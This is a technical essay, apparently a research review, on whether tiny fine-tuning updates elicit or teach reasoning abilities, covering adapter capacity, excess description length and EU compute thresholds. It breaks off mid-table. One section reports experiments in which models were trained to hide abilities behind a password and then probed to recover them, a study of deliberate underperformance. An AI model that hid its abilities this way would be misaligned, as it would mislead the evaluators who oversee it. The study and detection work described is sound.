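For p = 0.05, H(p) is 0.286, so recording which of seven billion weights changed takes 2.0 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. Even if every changed weight moved by a single bf16 step, recording whether it went up or down would take another 350 million bits. An update that leaves 95% of the weights unchanged can therefore hold a lot of new knowledge.

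These figures are upper limits, and a real update may contain much less information. Separate training runs tend to change many of the same weights, so which weights change is partly predictable. The training data and code may also be a much shorter description of the same update.

Thinking Machines estimates that typical training text carries about one bit of new information per token, since a language model can already predict much of it. At that rate, the 208 bits in a thirteen-parameter update are equivalent to about 200 tokens, or a paragraph of instructions. A paragraph could contain a new trick, but not arithmetic, algebra and a stock of theorems, so if a model uses these after such an update, they came from the starting model.

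### How much an adapter can store

A 16-bit parameter holds less than 16 bits of usable information, because training can't control every digit independently. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much it does hold. They trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from a set of 2,048, so a token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict one better than chance if training has stored something about it. If the trained model needs 300 bits to encode a sequence, for example, it has stored 404. Tan and colleagues tried larger and larger sets of sequences until the total number of bits stored stopped rising.

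| Trained part of a small language model | Parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter on all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter on feed-forward matrices | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank-3 adapter on all matrices | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Rank-1 adapter on all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Rank-8 adapter on attention matrices | 37,000 | 2.03 |

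On two larger models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the amount was still rising when training stopped. Thinking Machines had also used an estimate of two bits per parameter. If that estimate holds for a model with eight billion weights, a rank-1 adapter can store about six million bits. By the one-bit-per-token estimate, that is enough for the text of several dozen books.

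The same arithmetic applies to Ward and colleagues' rank-1 adapter, which recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning on 1,000 reasoning traces. It has between eight and nine million parameters, enough to store about 17 million bits. If the traces averaged 10,000 tokens, memorising all of them would take about 10 million bits, so the adapter may have had room for its entire training set. Fine-tuning is usually far too short to fill an adapter this way, but the adapter's size alone doesn't rule out that it learned something new from the traces.

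Parameter count is only a rough guide to capacity. The feed-forward adapter in the table stored 1.5 times as much as the attention adapter with about the same number of parameters. On Qwen2.5-0.5B it stored more than four times as much, though the attention adapter was sensitive to the learning rate on that model. This fits the finding that feed-forward adapters do better on real tasks.

*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) likewise finds that an adapter's capacity is finite and grows with rank. It reports that lower ranks can be more efficient per parameter, whereas Tan and colleagues found that efficiency rose with rank. Both findings may be right, since the 2026 paper tested recall of structured knowledge and Tan and colleagues tested random tokens.

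### How much a reward can teach

An adapter may be able to store far more information than its training supplies. Thinking Machines estimate that reinforcement learning supplies one bit of information per attempt. Their MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines therefore predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce R1-Zero's training.

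The estimate assumes a particular kind of algorithm, called a policy gradient method. Each attempt contributes a change to the weights of the form

(direction that makes this attempt more likely) × (reward minus the average reward)

The model's own attempt determines the direction of the update, and only the number that multiplies it depends on which answers are correct. That number has few possible values, so it can convey only a few bits. Thinking Machines notes that other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more information, for example by training the model to predict how its environment will respond.

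A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, and only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average is 0.011 bits per attempt, and if it never succeeds, the reward provides none.

Even so, a few bits can make a large difference to performance. Suppose a model finds the correct solution to a problem once in a million attempts. The rewards for a million attempts then carry about 21 bits in total, and picking out one option in a million takes about 20. Training the model to give that solution every time would raise its success rate from 0.0001% to 100% with about 20 bits of information.

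For a model that already understands language, 320,000 bits is a fair amount of information, equivalent to two or three ordinary books at one bit per token. The estimate explains why a rank-1 adapter has enough capacity for reinforcement learning, but it does not show whether the model learned anything new.

The estimate also covers only what the rewards reveal about correct answers, but training can store details of the model's own attempts too. Tan and colleagues trained rank-4 adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on three-digit addition, using either SFT or reinforcement learning. Both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. Compared with adapters trained on other additions, the SFT adapter had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the reinforcement learning adapter about 57. The model often produced the right answers by itself, so reinforcement learning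 had many chances to reward and store them.

### New abilities in very few bits

An update can add a new ability with very few bits. Suppose a model can carry out a standard decryption procedure but lacks the 128-bit key to a set of messages. No prompt will get it to read them, and 2¹²⁸ possible keys are too many to guess from. An update that supplies the key gives the model an ability it clearly lacked. At two bits per parameter, 64 parameters would be enough in principle.

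Tan and colleagues ran a smaller version of this test. They trained a model to answer questions about personnel records in the prompt. Among the training examples they hid questions about secret codes, whose answers appeared only as training targets. SFT stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in the eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none. In 1,536 attempts at each of the most frequently repeated two-digit codes, the model was right at most ten times. It never got an eight-digit code right.

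Both methods trained the same 2.2-million-parameter adapter on the same examples, so its size can't explain why the model learned the secrets with only one of them. The result depended on whether the training signal contained the answer or the model had to find it. This supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already produces, but the evidence concerns the training method, not the size of the update.

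A new procedure can take as few bits to specify as a key. If a model has 100 component skills, specifying a sequence of ten takes 10 × log₂ 100, or about 66 bits. The 208 bits in thirteen bf16 parameters could specify three such sequences. In Qu's composition-limited case, a model has every skill but never combines them in the right order. A tiny update could in principle supply that order, though the bit count doesn't show whether gradient descent would find the update.

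A large update may add almost nothing. Suppose a developer uses full fine-tuning to make a model write British spellings instead of American ones. Supervised training usually changes most of the stored weights, so the update would probably be dense. Yet the model could already produce both spellings, and a short prompt would have had the same effect.

### Bits that matter and bits that don't

David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, tried to measure how many of an update's bits its effect actually depends on. They trained an adapter, compressed it to various sizes, put each version back into the model and calculated how much of the improvement it retained:

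retained gain = (starting loss − loss with compressed adapter) / (starting loss − loss with original adapter)

The loss here is on text the adapter was not trained on. The behavioural rate is the size of the smallest compressed file that retains at least 90% of the gain. A better compression method could find a smaller file, so the measured rate is an upper limit on the true rate.

Minimising the error in an adapter's weights was a poor way to preserve the gain in one test on Mistral-7B. David and colleagues compressed the adapter to about one bit per value in two ways. Simple rounding retained 86% of the gain. A method designed to minimise the error in the weights achieved a slightly smaller error but retained only 3%, partly because it deleted small but important rows of the adapter's matrices.

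Removing information from an update can even improve a model. David and colleagues trained an adapter on mathematics questions paired with correct final answers but worked reasoning from other questions. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on the GSM8K word problems from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the damaged adapter raised the score to 82.9%, above the original 77.6%. When they kept only the strongest direction of the update, the model scored 81.4% with one bit per value and 39.6% with sixteen. Most of this difference arose because rounding to one bit also shrank the update, and scaling down the sixteen-bit version recovered most of the accuracy.

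The number of bits needed to learn to reason also depends on the starting model. David and colleagues trained seven models on the same three datasets and found that the behavioural rates differed substantially, and that the dataset with the highest rate for one model did not always have the highest rate for another. A model that already has most of what it needs may require fewer bits than one that does not.

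In a related example from the paper that introduced LoRA, Hu and colleagues suggested that retraining the whole model could certainly outperform a low-rank adapter if the task were in a different language from the pretraining text.

### Building skills on random weights

Another test of the argument uses networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If a restricted update can make one perform a task, the success of such an update doesn't show that earlier training supplied the ability.

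Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, proved that low-rank updates can turn a random network into any smaller one. Their main theorem concerns simple feed-forward networks. Take a frozen network with L layers and a target network with K layers, both of width D, where L is a multiple of K. If the adapters have rank

r ≥ D × K / L

then some choice of adapters makes the frozen network compute exactly the same function as the target. The theorem also allows the biases, the constants added in each layer, to change. It holds with probability 1 if both networks' weights are random.

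The proof relies on low-rank changes adding up across successive layers. An adapter of rank r in each of M layers can change the product of the layers' matrices by up to rank rM. If the target has one layer of width 100 and the frozen network has 100 layers, rank 1 is enough, because a hundred rank-1 changes can together produce a full-rank change.

So low rank does not by itself prevent an update from creating a new function, but the update still needs enough parameters. In the example, the rank-1 adapters have 200 parameters each and 20,000 in total, twice the 10,000 in the target's matrix. Zeng and Lee show that, in general, the adapters need at most about twice as many parameters as the target network. They also show that a lower rank is enough if the frozen network is already close to the target, as the argument for elicitation implies.

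The theorem shows that suitable adapters exist, but not that training would find them. Its version for transformers, the type of network used for language models, is also much weaker. It requires a rank of half the model's width (2,048 for a width of 4,096) to match an arbitrary transformer of the same size, and it leaves out the skip connections that real transformers have. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a rank-1 adapter could turn Llama into any other model.

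Other restricted updates are similarly powerful. Zeng and Lee cite a proof by Giannou and colleagues (2023) that training only the normalisation layers of a random network can make it match a much smaller target network. Tan and colleagues cite experiments by Hazan and colleagues (2026) in which adapters on frozen random networks recovered most of the accuracy of full training.

Tan and colleagues found that an adapter can store information just as well on a random model, without anything learned in pretraining. At first, a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on a random model, compared with 2.80 on a pretrained one, because the random model's output scores were too small for it to make confident predictions. When they added a single trainable number that scaled all the output scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained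 one.

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested which skills a model can learn as well as how much it can store. They froze the random middle layers of small two-layer transformers and trained only the embeddings, which convert tokens and their positions into vectors, and the output layer, which converts vectors back into tokens.

| Accuracy on new examples (%) | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 |
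|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 100.0 |
| Finding the value that goes with a label | 100.0 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100.0 | 26.6 | 100.0 |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 100.0 | 87.3 | 92.3 |

The wide random models did at least as well as the fully trained ones, but they were much worse at memorising arbitrary associations. In a separate test with models of width 128, training only the embeddings and output layer stored 0.41 bits per trained parameter, while full training stored 2.88.

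Zhong and Andreas conclude that these algorithms are already present in the random network, and that training only finds an encoding of the inputs and outputs that makes the algorithms usable. By that standard, a large random network contains many skills that nobody trained it to perform. If "already in the model" can mean this, we can infer little from it about what a model learned in pretraining.

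However, the trained embeddings and output layer of the wide model have about 400,000 parameters for addition modulo 199. These results show that training part of a network can produce real skills without useful pretraining, but they don't show that training a few dozen parameters could do the same for long-form reasoning.

A model can even gain an ability without any weight update. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a fully random transformer perform kernel regression, which predicts a value by averaging known examples, counting the closest ones more heavily. The prompt supplies the information about the task.

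### Short updates and unseen problems

A short update is strong evidence that a model has learned something general rather than only memorised its training problems. Zhu and colleagues use this to prove a minimum accuracy on new problems.

The proof has to allow for luck. If training can choose from a huge number of updates, some of them may do well on the training problems by chance. With fewer possible updates and more problems, this becomes less likely. For an update that takes C bits to describe, tested on m problems with n attempts at each, their theorem guarantees that

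accuracy on new problems ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

with probability at least 1 − δ. The new problems must come from the same source as the training problems.

The mathematics update takes 7,726 bits, and the training set has 456,285 problems. With 64 attempts per problem and δ = 0.05, the formula deducts 8.6 percentage points from the measured accuracy. Zhu and colleagues deduct about two more because they estimated that accuracy from a sample of 4,096 problems. If the update took three million bits, the deduction would exceed 100 points and the guarantee would be useless. In the four subjects Zhu and colleagues tested, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the starting model's.

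The description length excludes the starting model, the singular directions computed from its weights, and the random matrices that TinyLoRA fixes before training. Anyone rebuilding the fine-tuned model needs all of these, but they are the same for every possible update, so they don't increase the number of updates training could produce. The larger adapter that served as the teacher is also excluded, because the theorem depends only on how many final updates were possible, not on how much computation went into choosing one.

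The guarantee means the update can't have improved the score by storing answers to individual training problems. The update has only 0.017 bits per problem, so most of its effect must come from something that works across many problems. That could be a new ability, such as decrypting messages with a key the update supplies, or an ability the model already had, if the update only taught it to put its answer in the required box. Either kind of update would also work on unseen problems.

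### Information gained and performance gained

The original argument holds only as a limit on information. An update of n bits can add at most n bits to the starting model, so if n is small enough, large bodies of knowledge must have come from elsewhere. The argument sets no comparable limit on how far a benchmark score can rise.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) states a limit on how well a fine-tuned model can predict answers, measured in bits saved. The saving can't exceed the information the adapter stores about the task plus a term for correcting the starting model's predictions. In the paper's experiments, adapters that could store 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits saved 1.1, 1.9, 3.6 and 5.8 bits.

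A given saving in bits can produce almost any change in accuracy. Suppose a model always writes the most probable next token, and at a crucial step it gives the right token a probability of 49% and a wrong one 51%. If training swaps the two probabilities, the model goes from always taking the wrong step to always taking the right one, even though the log-probability of the right token has risen by less than 0.06 bits.

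Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, found this kind of mismatch when they trained adapters to reproduce texts word for word. The reduction in average loss followed a regular law:

loss reduction = c × r^α × ℓ^(−β) + b

Here r is the adapter's rank, ℓ is the length of the text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The formula explained at least 98% of the variation in tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, excluding cases where the loss was already low. But some adapters with almost no average loss still reproduced very little of the text correctly. The model could get a single hard token wrong, and every later token then depended on that mistake. In one set of tests, 28% of the first errors occurred at the same position in the text.

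Xu and colleagues trained the adapter to concentrate on tokens with a probability below one half, which gave much better recall at the same rank. On a test of memorised phone numbers, a rank-64 adapter for Llama went from 59.3% to 100% correct with no added capacity.

The last step of the size argument also fails because having most of the information a task requires doesn't imply being able to do it. Someone with a complete decryption program but no key has almost all the information needed to read a message, since the program may take millions of bits and the key only 128, but still can't read it. Similarly, a starting model might contain nearly everything that long-form reasoning requires and still be unable to do it.

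## Tests that separate eliciting from teaching

Researchers can more easily tell elicitation from teaching when they know what the starting model can do. They can train a model to hide an ability it has, or leave a subject out of its pretraining, and then measure how much fine-tuning it needs to recover the ability or learn the subject. Another approach, which works on any model, measures how much information the model learns from its training examples. This should be very little if fine-tuning only brings out an ability the model already has.

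### Abilities hidden on purpose

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Because the password reveals the ability, we can be certain the model has it. Some models had an ordinary password lock. Others had a lock the researchers developed to be harder to bypass, based on circuit-breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen inputs. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password, using prompts, steering and fine-tuning.

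On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both kinds of model, but steering failed. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning worked on the models with the stronger lock. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning a model, where possible, to find out what it can do.

So a failed attempt at elicitation is weak evidence that an ability is absent. This also applies to the hybrid experiment by Venhoff and colleagues, in which steering recovered little of the gain from SFT.

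However, these models are an easy case for fine-tuning because they had the complete ability until the researchers locked it, so fine-tuning only has to undo a recent change. A pretrained model that has never written a long solution may be missing much more.

### Subjects left out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite case. They removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on all the documents and then used circuit-breaking to suppress what it had learned about biological threats.

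Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the four-option test they started from, so to measure knowledge they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options together, and the filtered models scored about as well as guessing on it.

Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text gave the clearest contrast. It quickly restored the suppressed knowledge but did not change the filtered models' scores. Unrelated text can't teach a model the missing subject, so the restored knowledge must have been in the model already.

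O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on text about the subject itself. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with suppressed knowledge. Two of the four training runs used low-rank adapters and two used full fine-tuning, but the published curves average all four, so they don't show whether adapters taught the missing subject less well. Comparing the two methods would directly test whether a low-rank update can both elicit and teach.

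The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They lacked the facts but could still read and apply a text that supplied them, so whether they "had the ability" depends on whether that means knowing the facts or being able to use them.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measures the difference between hidden and missing knowledge. A model whose knowledge had been suppressed after training needed at most 50 steps of fine-tuning, or 13 million tokens on the subject, to match a model trained on everything. A model that had never read about the subject needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens. The effect of leaving a subject out may also grow with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining token by token, which set their largest models back by a factor of 7,000 in computing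 power on medicine.

The token counts depend on the model, the subject and the learning rate, so they are only comparable within one experiment. They can't be compared with the 1,000 reasoning traces that Ward and colleagues used, even though those traces may come to about 10 million tokens, close to the 13 million that restored the suppressed knowledge.

Even within one experiment, how slowly a model learns a subject depends on more than how little it already knows. *DETER* (2026) finds that actively suppressing a model's learning of medicine during pretraining makes the subject substantially harder to teach later than leaving it out of the training data does.

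It is also unclear whether results about facts apply to reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Checking a result or trying another method seems more like a tendency than a fact. Ordinary text also contains many small examples of people checking results and trying other methods, so it would be hard to pretrain a model that had never seen any.

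### Counting the information a model learns

Donoway and colleagues developed a measure that doesn't require knowing in advance what the starting model can do. They call it excess description length (EDL):

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th training example just before it trains on that example, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. Losses are in bits, so an answer to which the model gives a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits. Training can go through the data several times, but the sum includes only the losses from the first pass.

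Suppose that a model trains on 1,000 examples and its loss falls from 2 bits to 0.5. The fall could be sudden or gradual:

| How the loss falls | Sum of the losses | 1,000 × final loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits for the first 10 examples, then 0.5 | 515 bits | 500 bits | 15 bits |
| Steadily over all 1,000 examples | about 1,250 bits | 500 bits | about 750 bits |

The two models have the same loss before training and the same loss after it, so testing them only at those two points would not show a difference. But the first model learned what it needed from ten examples, while the second was still learning at the end.

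The name comes from a way of sending a fine-tuned model. Alice wants Bob to have a copy of a model she has trained. Bob has the starting model, the training settings and the questions, but not the answers. Alice sends the first answer in a code based on the starting model's predictions, which takes ℓ₁ bits. They both train on that answer, so their models remain identical, and she uses the updated model to encode the second. By the end, Bob has a copy of her model and Alice has sent ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ bits. Encoding n new answers with the final model would still take n × L_test bits. The difference between the two totals is the information that the model absorbed and can use on new examples.

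An earlier measure, by Whitney and colleagues (2021), subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could reach. That loss is usually unknown, so Donoway and colleagues subtract the loss the trained model reached.

A single EDL value doesn't show whether the model was taught, because there is no fixed number of bits at which elicitation ends. Donoway and colleagues look at how EDL per example changes with the amount of data. It should rise at first in teaching but fall from the start in elicitation, since the first few examples supply nearly everything the model needs.

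They explain the rise with a task made up of many separate facts. Suppose there are 100 equally common facts, and knowing the right one reduces the loss on a question by 3 bits. The table uses their average-case formula to compare this task with the elicitation example above.

| Training examples | 10 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL per example, elicitation (bits) | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
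| EDL per example, teaching 100 facts (bits) | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.30 |

After ten examples, the model has learned at most ten of the facts, which help little on new questions. With more examples, it learns more facts, and each one becomes useful on more of the test. After about 180 examples, most new examples repeat a fact the model has already learned, so it learns less per example. An experiment that began with 200 examples would show a falling curve in both cases, and a researcher could mistake teaching for elicitation.

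### Random labels, answer formats and rare skills

Donoway and colleagues use several other simplified cases to show what EDL does and doesn't count. In one, a coin toss decides whether each of 1,000 training answers is "yes" or "no", and sending the answers takes 1,000 bits. Sending each new answer with the final model still takes one bit, so EDL is zero. The model may have memorised every training answer, but this doesn't help it predict new ones. EDL can even be negative if the model becomes confident in patterns that don't exist.

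Answer formats are a more serious problem. Suppose a model has to learn to begin its answers with a set phrase, which takes five examples at 2 bits each. The format then adds 10 bits in total, or 1 bit per example in a dataset of ten and 0.1 in a dataset of a hundred. This falling curve looks like elicitation even if the model has not begun to learn the task itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

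EDL also gives little weight to rare skills, because it averages over the whole test. If a model learns a rule that saves 5 bits on one question in a hundred, the average improvement per example rises by only about 0.05 bits. EDL could therefore be low even when the model has improved a lot on an unusual kind of question.

Teaching a model a short secret could also be mistaken for elicitation. Suppose every training text begins with the same 128-bit key. Once the model has learned the key, predicting it adds almost no loss, so EDL per example falls as the dataset grows. Elicitation produces the same pattern, but here the starting model could not have known the key.

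EDL also depends on the training settings. If a lower learning rate meant that the model in the first example needed 100 training examples instead of 10, its EDL would be 150 bits instead of 15, even though its prior knowledge was the same. Comparisons are only fair if the training method stays the same.

### A controlled comparison

The best evidence that EDL can separate eliciting from teaching comes from changing what a model knows and repeating the measurement. Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model learned a skill such as multiplication, written with operator symbols, before training on the target task. The target task had shown the pattern for teaching, but after this preparation it showed the pattern for elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The earlier training was the only intended difference, so the change is good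 evidence that EDL responds to whether the model already has the skill.

Shuffling the labels reduced EDL to nearly zero, as the theory predicts. The patterns for elicitation and teaching appeared in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and the small model TinyStories-1B.

*Bits That Count* reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example bring out a large part of a model's maximum performance. The study covers arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Its controlled experiments link these patterns to what the model knew beforehand.

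According to Donoway and colleagues, an adapter falls behind full fine-tuning when EDL per trained parameter passes a threshold, which is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and over 1 bit for teaching. An elicitation task with an EDL of 15 bits would therefore need between 150 and 1,500 trained parameters.

An adapter can store about two bits per parameter, so limited storage could explain the threshold for teaching but not the much lower threshold for elicitation. Something else must limit the smallest adapters. Perhaps they have so few parameters that no possible adjustment brings out the ability well. Donoway and colleagues regard the theoretical basis for both thresholds as an open question.

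This may also help explain why, in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered at most half of the gain from full fine-tuning, while recovering nearly all of it took thousands. In bf16, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits. The parameters were also chosen at random rather than for their usefulness to the task.

A logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the recovered share, which rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off near the top. The study found the same kind of relationship across different tasks, model sizes and model families. It describes this as a potential way to distinguish elicitation from teaching. "Potential" is fair, because making the distinction would require knowing how the curve differs when the starting model is known to lack the ability.

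### The shortest program for a task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues take a different approach and ask how much information has to be added to a model before it reaches a given score. They define the complexity of a task T at score δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

For example, a program that solves 90% of the GSM8K word problems without a language model would presumably be very long, because it would need code to interpret English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. A program that can call a good model might need only a short prompt. The difference in length is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

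There is no general way to find the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on the shortest length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried programs that contain a prompt, programs that contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model when they run, and programs that contain an adapter's weights. Prompts did best at the shortest lengths and training examples at medium ones. Adapters were only competitive among the longest programs, so writing out an adapter's weights is a fairly inefficient way to describe a small update.

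They applied these methods to three pretrained-only models: SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights, and two Olmo3 models with 7 billion and 32 billion. Without any adaptation, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model to 72.2%. Most of those bits are probably Python code, since the scripts for using a prompt take 3,704 bits by themselves. If the program used a prompt, the compressed prompt took 654 bits.

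A few hundred bits can't teach a model English and arithmetic, so it must have learned both in pretraining. Part of the gain probably comes from the answer format. A much longer program of about 150 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and even the longest programs did little better.

Randomly initialised models are a useful comparison because they certainly lack the ability. With the same methods, a random version of Olmo3-7B scored 1.1% on GSM8K at best, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%. Researchers have trained random networks to do simple algorithmic tasks, but in this experiment neither the training data nor the adapters could supply what the model had learned about word problems in pretraining.

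### What instruction tuning adds

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared pretrained-only models with versions their developers had trained further. Pretrained-only Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) to reach its best score on GSM8K, and 25 million bits (3 megabytes) on a test of instruction following. For the versions with further training, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits (a little over a kilobyte) made almost no difference to the score. High scores were already possible after pretraining, but the later training made them reachable with much shorter programs.

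The largest figure is for SmolLM3, whose pretrained version reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. This is probably a large overestimate of the program length needed. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take 48 billion bits, so the program seems to contain the entire fine-tuned model. A program that instead contained the training data and used it to reproduce the model would be far shorter. The estimates in megabytes are therefore more reliable than the one in gigabytes.

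The developers of both models had also included the training problems for GSM8K and the instruction-following test in the later training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain why such short programs were enough. The models may already have learned these particular tasks, leaving little for a program to add.

These results change what we can conclude from a small update to an instruction-tuned model. The 13-parameter update of Morris and colleagues and the adapters of Li and colleagues and Ward and colleagues started from such models. Whatever these models already contained could have come from the developer's fine-tuning, which may have involved far more data than the small update. These experiments therefore provide little support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which a model learns almost everything in pretraining.

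Experiments on pretrained-only models are better evidence for that claim, but very small updates have worked less well on those models. Morris and colleagues' 196-parameter update recovered much less of the gain on a pretrained-only model than on an instruction-tuned one. Thinking Machines trained rank-1 adapters on pretrained-only Llama, but those adapters had millions of parameters.

### Long chains of thought

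None of the experiments with hidden, filtered or suppressed knowledge tested long-form reasoning. Hofstätter and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and a code-writing task. O'Brien and colleagues tested models without instruction tuning on factual questions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured mathematical reasoning with GSM8K, whose problems need only a few steps.

The studies of learned information come closer. *Bits That Count* includes complex multi-step reasoning, though the solutions may not run to thousands of words. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that its curve extends to reasoning models and holds when models use more computing power to answer. But the curve describes the recovered share, which doesn't show what the starting model could already do.

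The theory behind EDL also covers only supervised fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues say it would need further development to cover reinforcement learning, which has produced most of the successes with extremely small updates.

For supervised training on long traces, existing loss curves allow a rough estimate. In Thinking Machines' single-pass runs, the loss fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. Suppose that the loss falls by c bits per trace whenever the amount of data grows tenfold. Adding up the losses over n traces and subtracting n times the final loss gives

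EDL ≈ n × c / ln 10 ≈ 0.43 × c × n

EDL per trace is therefore about 0.43c, regardless of how many traces the model trains on. This fits neither pattern, since EDL per trace should fall from the start in elicitation and rise at first in teaching. The model keeps learning from each new trace, but much of what it learns may be the teacher's wording and layout, which count towards the loss just as the reasoning does. Measuring the loss only on the final answer would not solve the problem, because it would also exclude the reasoning.

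## Cheap adapters and the rules for modified open models

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have had to decide who is responsible for a modified AI model without knowing whether the modification elicited an existing ability or taught a new one. Most of their rules set thresholds for training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications. Even the larger reasoning fine-tunes fall far below these thresholds, so a company or hobbyist can turn an open model into a long-form reasoner without reaching them.

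### What an upgrade costs

Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model. To improve its reasoning, they need training data, enough GPUs to hold the model, and some knowledge of machine learning. Ward and colleagues trained their rank-1 adapter on one machine with eight GPUs, making five passes through about 10 million tokens of reasoning traces.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a standard formula for estimating the computation in such a run:

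C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting every pass. For each token, a weight takes part in about two operations when the model reads the text, two more when the training algorithm traces the error back through the model, and two more when it calculates how that weight should change. Qwen2.5-32B has 32.5 billion weights, so five passes through 10 million tokens come to 6 × 32.5 billion × 50 million, or about 10¹⁹ operations. (An adapter needs roughly a third less, because training doesn't have to calculate changes to the frozen weights.)

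The Commission's other method estimates compute by multiplying the number of GPUs, their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One of its worked examples assumes 989 trillion operations per second per GPU and 50% utilisation. At those values, eight GPUs perform 10¹⁹ operations in about 40 minutes. Real runs are less efficient, but ten hours on all eight would cost $240 at $3 per GPU-hour. Wang and colleagues' adapter for a much smaller model cost $9.

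The result is also easy to share. At two bytes per parameter, Ward and colleagues' adapter takes up about 17 megabytes, compared with 65 gigabytes for the model. They published the adapter's weights separately, so users can download the model from Alibaba and combine it with the adapter themselves, and nobody has to distribute the modified model. The adapter does nothing without the model it was trained for, so rules about placing models on the market are hard to apply to it. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include uploading one to a public repository, but not publishing an adapter by itself.

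### The European one-third criterion

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source providers are exempt from most of the documentation. The act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of models with systemic risk, including open-source ones, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

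The act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. In the Commission's view, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-weight model, the formula gives 6 × 32.5 billion × 18 trillion, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A third of that is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 120,000 times the compute needed for five passes through 10 million tokens. Both runs train the same model, so the number of weights cancels out and the ratio depends only on the amount of text. A modifier would have to train on 6 trillion tokens to reach the criterion.

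Much larger reasoning fine-tunes also fall short. The last two rows of the table assume that a trace or an attempt averages 10,000 tokens.

| Training | Tokens trained on | A third of the original model's tokens | Times below the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
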